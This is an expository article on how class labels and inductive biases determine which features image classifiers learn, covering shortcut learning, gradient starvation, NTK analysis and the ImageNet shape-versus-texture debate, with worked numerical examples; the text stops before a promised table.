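# How Class Labels Shape the Concepts a Model Learns, and How Well This Works

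## What does a class label tell a network?

Supervised learning trains a model on examples labelled with the right answer. People collect inputs, such as photographs, chest X-rays or e-mails, and give each one a class label that names its category, like "cow" or "camel", "pneumonia" or "healthy", "spam" or "not spam". A training program adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels, and the builders then use it on unlabelled inputs. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, treats this as the central form of learning in current AI. He even includes language models, which train on predicting missing or upcoming words and so get their labels from the text itself. In the classic case, though, people choose the labels and mean something by them.

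The intended concept is what annotators mean by a label. An annotator who labels a photograph "cow" means an animal that would still be a cow in a barn, in snow or on a beach. The training program receives only the photograph and a code for the word. How much of the intended concept the network learns depends on how the program uses that code.

### From pixels to a probability

A digital image enters a neural network as a long list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The results are the layer's activations, and training adjusts the weights. If an activation goes up whenever the picture contains, say, a vertical edge or a patch of green, later layers can use that property. Any property of the input that a network can compute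 is a feature. Rothschild notes evidence that features in image networks grow more abstract from layer to layer, from edges and textures to parts of objects. He is less sure that this holds outside vision.

Engineers designed the features in older image classifiers, and training updated only the final classifying step, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. AlexNet, a network that entered the 2012 ImageNet challenge (a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories), trained eight layers together on raw pixels. It cut the share of images whose true label fell outside the model's top five guesses from 26.2% to 15.3%. From then on, labels shaped the features as well as how the last layer used them.

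A feature is something a network computes from one input. A concept is what a person uses to sort things in any setting. The outline of a cow's head is a feature that belongs to the concept of a cow, but a network can also compute features that don't, such as green in the lower half of the picture.

The last layer computes one score per class, and each score is a weighted sum of features. If a_k is the activation of feature k, and w_jk is the weight from that feature to class j, then (leaving out a constant) the score is

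s_j = Σ_k w_jk · a_k

Scores can be negative or very large, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The class with the highest score gets the highest probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* shows that only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. It falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1, and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong class.

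### One training step

Suppose an annotator has labelled a photograph "cow", and a classifier with three classes gives it scores of 2 for camel, 1 for cow and 0 for horse. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Camel gets the highest probability, and the loss is about 1.41.

The program lowers the loss using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each score went up a little. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient is the prediction minus the label, where the label has a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. Here the label is (0, 1, 0) and the gradient is about (0.67, −0.76, 0.09). Training moves against the gradient, so the cow score goes up. The camel and horse scores go down, each in proportion to its predicted probability.

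Each class score is a weighted sum of feature activations, so training changes the score by adjusting the weights. The gradient on the weight from feature k to class j is the gradient on score j times the activation of feature k. Suppose the photograph activates a grass texture at 1 and a horn shape at 0.5, while a sand texture stays at 0. For the class "cow", the weight gradients are then −0.76 for grass, −0.38 for horns and 0 for sand. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from grass to "cow" rises by 0.076 and the weight from horns by 0.038. If the network then processes the same photograph again, the probability of "cow" is about 0.28, up from 0.24, and four fifths of the rise in the cow score is due to the grass.

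The training step does not take into account that the annotator was looking at the animal. It strengthens the connection from every active feature to "cow" in proportion to the feature's activation, and it weakens the connections from the same features to "camel" and "horse". The backpropagation algorithm carries the same error back through the earlier layers, so the features change along with their weights.

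A single picture has little effect on what the network learns. Over a whole training set, the pushes add up and many of them cancel. Blue sky appears behind both cows and camels, so cow photographs raise the weight linking it to the "cow" label and camel photographs lower it. In the textbook's notation, the total push on a last-layer weight is the average, over all the examples, of the feature's activation times the model's error. A feature that often appears with the label gains weight, whether it is part of the animal, like horns, or part of the background, like grass.

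Using the grass to recognize a cow is correct by the standard of the loss. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the model's predicted probability for each class matches the true probability given the input. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry product photo. If six such photos in ten show a shirt and the other four show a T-shirt, the best prediction is 60% shirt and 40% T-shirt. The "true" probability is the one in the data that the training examples come from. If nine in ten cows in that data stand on grass, and few other animals do, then grass is real evidence of a cow.

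### Ten bits

A label that picks one of 1,000 equally common classes carries about 10 bits of information, and less if some classes are more common than others. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) estimated that supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, compared with millions for training that predicts one part of the input from another. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but the low end matches the 10 bits calculated above. A million such labels carry about 10 million bits in total, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters to set.

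A class label picks one name from a list, which takes ten bits for a list of 1,024 names. The label does not indicate where the animal is in the picture, which pixels led the annotator to the answer, or what would have changed the annotator's mind.

Class labels also leave out how the classes relate to one another. Numbering the classes would imply false relationships. If a shop numbers its garments from 1 to 10, for example, a prediction of 5.5 could fall halfway between a coat and a sandal. The usual code, a row of zeros with a single 1, avoids this by placing every pair of classes √2 apart, so a cow is as far from a horse as from a teapot. Similarly, if a model gives a cow photograph 70% for "cow", the loss is the same whether the other 30% went to "horse" or to "teapot". A trained network may well produce similar activations for cows and horses, but that similarity comes from the pictures.

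### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A class label does not specify which features of an image a network should use. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example, a hypothetical training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on it reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

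This is a thought experiment, although later papers sometimes report it as a result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, says that Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network on cows and camels. For cows, their paper, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), shows only the tags that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, produced for three photographs. A cow on a pasture was tagged "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. The third photograph, also at the water's edge, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". These three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but they are consistent with the thought experiment.

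The logic is easier to see in a version small enough to solve by hand. Give the model two features. The animal feature is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and the background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training set every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the two results, which gives the cow score minus the camel score, and softmax turns that difference into a probability. Here are three possible settings of the weights:

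| Animal weight | Background weight | P(cow), cow on grass | P(cow), camel on sand | P(cow), cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

All three models classify every training picture correctly, with the same loss of about 0.018 per picture. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 4 gives the same result, and a million more photographs of the same two kinds would not distinguish between these models. Raising the weights lowers the loss further, but equally for the animal rule and the background rule. If training starts with both weights at zero, it moves towards the kind of model in the bottom row, because the two features are equal in every training picture and so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Although that model classifies every training picture correctly, it does no better than chance on a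 picture of a cow at the beach.

Real features are rarely so evenly matched. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the story into a formal data set in which the animal signal is a hundred times weaker than the background, so a rule that uses only the animal needs large weights. When several rules fit the data, the one a network learns depends on such differences in signal strength as well as on the labels.

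The labels on these pictures can't determine whether a network learns to identify cows by grass or by shape, so it needs other information. In the toy set, one picture of a cow on sand would be enough. For real data, Arjovsky and colleagues propose recording where the pictures came from. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape presumably does not. The common practice of shuffling all the pictures together destroys that information. The proposal only helps where the misleading link varies between sources, a condition that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also states in its work on text classifiers.

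### Three tests of success

In this example, grass is a shortcut feature. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a feature that helps a model do well on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data differ systematically. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, belongs to the intended concept and still predicts the label when conditions change.

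The claim that a model has learned what a cow is could then mean any of three things. The first is accuracy on similar data, meaning that the model gives correct answers on new examples from the same source as the training set. The second is reliance on core features under distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data the model is given later. Researchers measure reliance by changing or removing one feature, for instance by moving the cow from grass to sand, and checking whether the answer changes. The third is a matching representation, meaning that the network's pattern of activations contains something that corresponds to the concept.

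Accuracy on similar data is by far the easiest to measure, but it doesn't measure reliance. The usual test set is a random sample from the same collection as the training pictures, so it contains the same coincidences, and all three models in the table would score 100% on it.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could classify these images correctly by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between location and class. It had learned to use location, which fit the training data as well as shape did.

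A good score easily misleads people because they assume it was achieved the way they would have achieved it. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption". Their example is laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour.

Beery and colleagues measured the gap on a more realistic task. They trained a standard image network of the time to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place. Each location therefore has its own nearly constant background. The network got 19.06% wrong on pictures taken at the training locations on other days, and 41.04% wrong on pictures from new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference.

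The scenery may not explain all of the errors. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, errors fell at both sets of locations but still more than doubled between them, from 8.14% at the old locations to 19.56% at the new ones. A box around an animal still contains some ground, and lighting and camera angle also change with the location. A drop in accuracy under distribution shift is a sign that part of the learned rule did not carry over, but finding out which part requires varying the features one at a time.

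Good behaviour under distribution shift does not show what the representation looks like, either. For the animal rule in the top row of the table, let a be the animal feature and b the background. A network could compute a and b separately and weight them 4 and 0, or it could compute a + b and a − b and weight each of them 2. Since 2(a + b) + 2(a − b) = 4a, the two networks give identical answers for every picture, including the cow on sand, but neither internal number in the second network stands for the animal alone. A researcher could still recover the animal feature by averaging the two numbers, so whether the second network represents the animal depends largely on what counts as a match. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues note that the classifier on top can undo any invertible transformation of the representation, leaving the outputs unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues also point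 out that ordinary training does not require intermediate representations to make sense to people.

A network can also learn a concept without using it to classify. A network that follows the background rule may compute a clean animal feature and give it a weight of zero. Someone inspecting its activations would find that feature, but the network would still classify a cow on the beach as a camel.

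## When several features fit the labels, which does the network use?

The cow and camel pictures fit a rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds equally well, and real photographs fit vastly more rules. In *Magical Categories*, an essay on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2008) counted the possible concepts for black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Each of the 65,536 pixels is either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. If a concept is any way of sorting all of these pictures into positive and negative examples, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts, and a training set determines only how the pictures in it are sorted.

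We can do the same count for the toy data. Two animals and two backgrounds make four kinds of picture, and there are 16 ways to label them "cow" or "camel". Training pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand fix the labels for two of the four kinds, so four rules remain: go by the animal, go by the background, answer "cow" if the picture has either a cow's shape or grass, or answer "cow" only if it has both.

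Yudkowsky was objecting to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. If the training pictures for "smile" show smiling people, frowning people, cats, boats and cars, a rule that counts a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile fits them as well as a rule that doesn't, because no such object appears among them. Yudkowsky adds that the training data sometimes lacks information that even an ideal learner would need. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece carry no information about whether to switch off a patient's life support, because the people who labelled them never had to consider such a patient.

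He also retells a popular story about an army's neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He never found an original source for it, so it is an illustration and not evidence.

If training picked at random from all the rules that fit the labels, it would be right about a new picture only half the time, because for every rule that gives the right answer, another differs only on that picture. Networks do far better. AlexNet's top five guesses included the true label for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses from 1,000 labels. So something besides the labels narrows down the rules. This is the inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some rules and not others. It comes from the network's architecture, its random starting weights and the training algorithm.

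Yudkowsky accepts this, and calls supervised learning "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias", but he doubts that the bias will match what the labellers had in mind. Critics answer that deep networks tend to learn simple rules, and that separate training runs produce similar enough networks for researchers to predict what a network will learn. But a simple rule can still be wrong, like "grass means cow". The disagreement is therefore about which biases real networks have, which researchers can measure.

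### Colour, shape and texture

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how well each feature predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) avoided this problem in *What shapes feature representations?* by generating their own images. Each of the 100,000 images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They could therefore make two features match perfectly, for instance by making every triangle red and every trapezoid orange. A network asked to name the shape in these images can get every answer right from the colour alone.

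They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, and used probes to test what each network represented. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. If it can predict the object's colour from the activations, then the network represents colour in a form that is easy to read out.

The probes could read out the features even from untrained networks, whose weights were random. Colour was the easiest to read out (perfectly, from AlexNet's last convolutional layer), followed by shape and then texture. These differences remained after training. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two layers, shape was harder to read out than before training. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, the network represented shape better.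 ResNet-50 showed the same order.

A likely reason is that each training step changes a last-layer weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. If the random initial weights produce activations that vary with colour, the last layer can use colour from the first step on. Until the earlier layers change, it can make little use of a feature that barely affects those activations.

The order in which networks favor features depends on the images. Hermann and Lampinen drew textures fine enough to recognize within a 10-by-10-pixel square. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs tend to use texture more than shape. The link between a feature's rank before training and its rank afterwards is more likely to carry over to other data.

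All of these features were perfect predictors, so the network lost no accuracy by using any one of them. A second experiment made the easy feature a worse predictor than the hard one. The input was a row of 32 ones and zeros. The first half carried the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The second half carried the hard feature, which was based on XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone predicts the answer, and no weighted sum of the two can compute XOR, so a network needs a hidden layer to do so.

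The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time in every run, and the researchers varied the easy one from 50% (useless) to 100%. They measured reliance on each feature by testing the network on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature was useless, the network used the hard one. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature. If the two features' errors are independent, the most accurate rule at that point is to follow the hard feature whenever they disagree, so the network lost accuracy by relying more on the feature that was easier to learn. The network had five layers and was trained on 256 examples, and larger data sets might change the point at which it starts to favor the easy feature.

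Probes of the network's representation could reliably read the hard feature only when the network used it. They could read the easy feature fairly well even when it didn't predict the labels.

The experiments also give evidence about whether networks learn predictably. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly pairs of networks grouped the same images, with 1 as perfect agreement. Pairs trained to recognize shape scored 0.62 on average, about the same as untrained pairs, but pairs trained on texture scored 0.41. In the experiment with ones and zeros, networks that learned the easy feature resembled one another much more than networks that had to learn the hard one. The regularity that critics of the counting argument point to therefore seems greater for easy features.

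### Predictivity and availability

In these experiments, one feature predicts the label better and another is easier for the network to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named these two properties predictivity and availability and built data sets in which they could set each separately.

Every example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is then a guess at the label, and predictivity is the probability that this guess is right:

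ρ_i = Pr(y = sign(z_i))

A larger μ separates the classes more and raises the predictivity. The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at ρ_c = 0.9, which requires a μ of about 1.28. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 requires a μ of about 1.04.

To vary availability, they embedded the two numbers in an input x of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and the factors α set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. If α_s is 64 times α_c, the shortcut varies over a range 64 times as large, but this does not make it a better predictor of the label. Any classifier that reads both directions could undo the scaling. The researchers also made a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network.

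They trained networks on 3,200 examples and then tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many on which the two features disagree. With the network's decision ŷ coded as 1 or 0, reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of test points. A network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and equal use gives 0.

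Some use of the shortcut is right on these data, because it does carry information. The shortcut bias is therefore the difference from the best possible classifier:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

In the example that Hermann and colleagues plot, a trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. By a rough calculation, when the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the features have the correlation of 0.6 that the researchers built in, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Its reliance score is about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.53 would score about −0.14, which is close to equal use of the two features.

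When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew as the researchers added layers. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, than in otherwise identical linear networks. One hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. Networks need depth and nonlinearity to learn a concept like "cow", so builders can't avoid the bias by leaving them out.

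According to a mathematical argument in the same paper, the output of a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ. For example, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with 0.9 once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available. In a linear network, availability makes no difference. The proof assumes that examples of a class lie very close together, and it replaces the exact ReLU formula with an approximation. The sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative on, so the result shows which feature has more influence but not how much more.

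In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its size. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The network relied more on the circle the larger it was compared with the square. When the circle was four times the size, the network relied on it even when it predicted the label less well than the square did. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the animal, which may be part of why networks pick up on grass.

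They checked this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds in front of water or land. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" place fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. These changes didn't affect how well the bird predicted the label, so they are good evidence that availability has its own effect in photographs too.

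### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation may explain why the network doesn't learn the easy feature first and then add the other one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave this name to a mechanism in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

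The mechanism follows from the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on an example depends only on the margin m, which is the score of the labelled class minus the score of the other class:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The error signal scales every weight change on that example. It equals the probability the model still assigns to the wrong class, 1/(1 + e^m).

| Margin | Probability of the right class | Error signal |
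|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

At the start of training, the margin is about zero, and both features receive a strong error signal. The shortcut feature is more available, so the margin grows mostly through its weight. Once the shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 5, the error signal on that example has dropped to about 0.007, about 1/75 of its initial value. The example then hardly changes the core feature's weight, even if that feature is present and perfectly predictive.

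For example, suppose the shortcut has an activation of 3 and the core feature an activation of 1, both always point to the right class in training, and both weights start at zero. Each training step raises the shortcut's weight three times as much as the core feature's, and the larger activation then triples its contribution to the score. When the margin reaches 5, the shortcut supplies 4.5 of it and the core feature 0.5. If the two then disagree on a new example, the shortcut outweighs the core feature by 4, and the network gives the right class a probability of about 2%. If the network had trained without the shortcut for the same number of small steps, the core feature alone would have produced a margin of about 2.6, five times the 0.5 it supplies here.

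In Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition of starvation, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength in a two-class task if the features are slightly coupled and the network is wide enough to behave as a linear function of its weights. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem can't separate the two.

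In one experiment, a small network learned to separate two interlocking classes of points on a plane, using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, a nearly vertical line could separate them. The network then learned that line and ignored the points' vertical position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers (methods that restrain the weights) did not make it use the vertical position.

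They also tested a more realistic task, telling blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures showed blond men, so a person's sex helped to predict their hair colour. A standard ResNet-50 classified 94.6% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 40.4% in its worst group, blond men. Accuracy in that group rose to 83.2% when the researchers added a penalty on large output scores, which limits the margin and so keeps the error signal from fading. This supports the mechanism, although they tuned four settings of the penalty for the task.

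Another of their experiments is weaker evidence of starvation. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on test images whose colours were mostly reversed, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. But the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour matched it in 80% to 90% of the training images. Colour was therefore the better predictor as well as the easier one to learn, so a network could use it without any starvation.

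Starvation helps when training and test data come from the same source. If the strong feature predicts the labels in both, the network is less likely to pick up weak features that are only noise. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move of every game. A network that learns to follow the arrow learns nothing more from the book, even though it contains everything the network needs to learn chess.

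### Shortcuts without large margins

The calculation above assumed that the shortcut is right on every example. A network that uses the grass-and-sand rule will mislabel a cow in the desert with high confidence, so the error signal is close to 1 and the picture has a large effect on the weights. Even so, a few such exceptions often don't correct the rule, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a reason why.

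NTK stands for the neural tangent kernel. For every pair of inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one of them changes the network's output for the other. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training. Mathematicians can then split the outputs into independent patterns (eigenfunctions), each with a number λ, its eigenvalue, that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern after time t shrinks as

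e^(−ηλt)

where η is the step size. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network still has 63% of the slower pattern's error left when it has removed 99% of the faster one's.

Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on data that fall into clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. When the cluster centres are at similar distances from the origin, the patterns of large clusters have large eigenvalues. The network therefore quickly learns a shortcut that most examples share.

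It also keeps its advantage after training has finished. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on the pattern for cluster k comes to

w_k = π_k · ‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k · ‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%. With a variance of 1, the large cluster gets 5.2 times the weight of the small one. With a variance of 0.01, it gets only 1.09 times the weight. So exceptions can correct the rule when the examples in a cluster are nearly identical, but much less so when they are as varied as real photographs.

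This also explains an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found linear networks unbiased. Their proof assumed very little variance within a class and dealt with how strongly a feature appears in each input, whereas Lim and colleagues study how many of the examples contain the feature.

Large margins can't be the whole explanation for shortcuts, because shortcuts can remain even when the margins are kept small. Lim and colleagues show that as the penalty on large scores becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the same decision boundary as one trained with squared-error loss, and that boundary still favours the large clusters. This is consistent with the improvement on CelebA, which came from a carefully tuned penalty.

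Their evidence is weaker outside the linear case. They trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which followed the rule that the network seemed to be using. The shortcut labels were better aligned with the kernel's large eigenvalues, as the theory predicts. They were also closer to the network's answers on test data, but that was inevitable because the researchers had found these labels by looking at the network's answers.

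### A theorem that points the other way

The research so far suggests that a network trained on labels learns whatever features are common and easy to learn. But *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on class labels recovers all the factors that produced the data, including those that nobody labelled.

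They assume that each input x comes from a list of hidden factors z, such as an object's size, position and colour. The list is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class has a central point v_c on this sphere, and its examples scatter around that point evenly in every direction, following the von Mises–Fisher distribution:

p(z | c) ∝ e^(κ v_c · z)

A larger κ means a tighter cluster. There must be enough classes, and they must point in enough different directions. Different values of the factors must always produce different inputs, so that no information about the factors is lost. Training must also reach the lowest loss possible for any continuous network with a linear last layer.

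At the lowest possible loss, the model's probabilities equal the true ones. For two equally common classes c and c′, the logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities is κ(v_c − v_c′) · z, where z is the vector of hidden factors. The model's version is β(w_c − w_c′) · f(x), where f(x) is the activations, w the last-layer weights and β a scaling factor. The two must be equal for every input, so for each pair of classes, a weighted sum of the activations equals a weighted sum of the hidden factors. With enough pairs, f(x) has to be a linear function of z, and a linear probe can read out every factor.

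The same equations show why the number of classes matters. Two classes fix only one weighted sum of the factors, and recovering d factors this way takes at least d + 1 classes. A classifier trained only to separate cows from camels is therefore not guaranteed to recover animal and background as separate factors.

According to the theorem, recovering the factors depends mostly on how the data arise and little on what people meant by the labels. The theorem also covers training in which every picture is its own class, as long as the data meet the other assumptions. In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues found that networks trained with real class labels recovered the factors somewhat better than networks trained with such arbitrary ones in all but one setting.

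In simulations that met the assumptions, with 100 classes and five factors, a weighted sum of the activations accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors in very tight clusters (κ of 50 instead of 10). When networks were trained only to name the object in computer-generated pictures of simple objects, the size read from their activations had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for the size read from the raw pixels. Results were weaker on photographs of a real scene, where the correlation for one coordinate of the object's position was 0.71.

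Real data sets may break the assumptions in several ways. The scatter around each class has to be equally wide in every direction, so every class must contain every combination of factors at least occasionally. A data set with no cows on sand doesn't meet that condition. The classes also have to overlap, so that even a perfect model is unsure about some inputs and the loss never gets close to zero. Most photographs of cows and camels leave no doubt about the animal, so the error signal shrinks and gradient starvation occurs. The poor result for tight clusters fits this explanation, although Reizinger and colleagues suggest that it occurs because samples crowd around the class centres. Natural images also probably have far more than 20 factors, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss.

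The assumptions fail for Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, for example. Shape and colour always went together in the training data, so the network could fit the labels without representing the two separately, and shape became harder to read out than in an untrained network.

Reizinger and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, using pictures that annotators had labeled for properties such as shape, texture and brightness. Probes could detect most of these properties significantly better than chance, though they could detect a few, including brightness, even in the raw pixels or in an untrained network. The researchers suggest that because the networks represent shape, standard training may already limit shortcut learning. The result doesn't establish this, because a probe measures only what a network represents, not what it uses to classify. Even a network that met every condition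 of the theorem would use the background as evidence wherever backgrounds differ between classes.

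## Did ImageNet labels give networks human object concepts?

People name objects mostly by their shape. Testing whether ImageNet networks do the same is one way to compare the human concept behind a label with the concept a network learned from it.

ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs. Most research uses the smaller set from the challenge that AlexNet entered, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The class names come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, in which a tabby is a kind of cat and a cat is a kind of animal. Standard training discards this hierarchy, because the codes for the 1,000 classes are all equally far apart. The classes also differ in breadth, and more than a hundred of them are breeds of dog.

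Networks trained on ImageNet do very well on new photographs from the collection. A standard ResNet-50 includes the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of them. Researchers disagree about how it does this.

### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another. One of their pictures has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

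The full test had 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures, drawn from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks in the study had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so each cue was recognizable on its own. Human participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

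Among the answers that matched either cue, people went by shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and 17.2% and 31.2% for the other two networks. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue. There were many of these because style transfer made many of the pictures hard for both people and networks to recognize.

ImageNet's labels may not require a network to learn whole shapes, because small details predict most of them. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only add up evidence from small patches and can't relate distant parts of the picture. A BagNet's top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and for 86.4% with patches of 33 by 33.

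The researchers then kept the labels but repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On this Stylized-ImageNet, the accuracy of the BagNet with the smallest patches fell to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0%, and it now classified the cue-conflict pictures by shape 81% of the time. It also transferred well to ordinary photographs, with a top-five accuracy of 82.6%, whereas the network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. So the same architecture, trained with the same 1,000 labels, can learn a rule based mostly on shape or mostly on texture, depending on the training pictures.

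### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in the cue-conflict test. First, the "texture" in the pictures also included colour and pieces of shape. A chair texture, for example, can contain recognizable parts of chairs. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the picture contained much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. In the terms used earlier, the texture was more available. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards choosing by shape.

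Their alternative is to remove one cue from an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, such as an animal's outline. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty participants and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and this time people chose from an alphabetical list of names. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the participants and networks kept.

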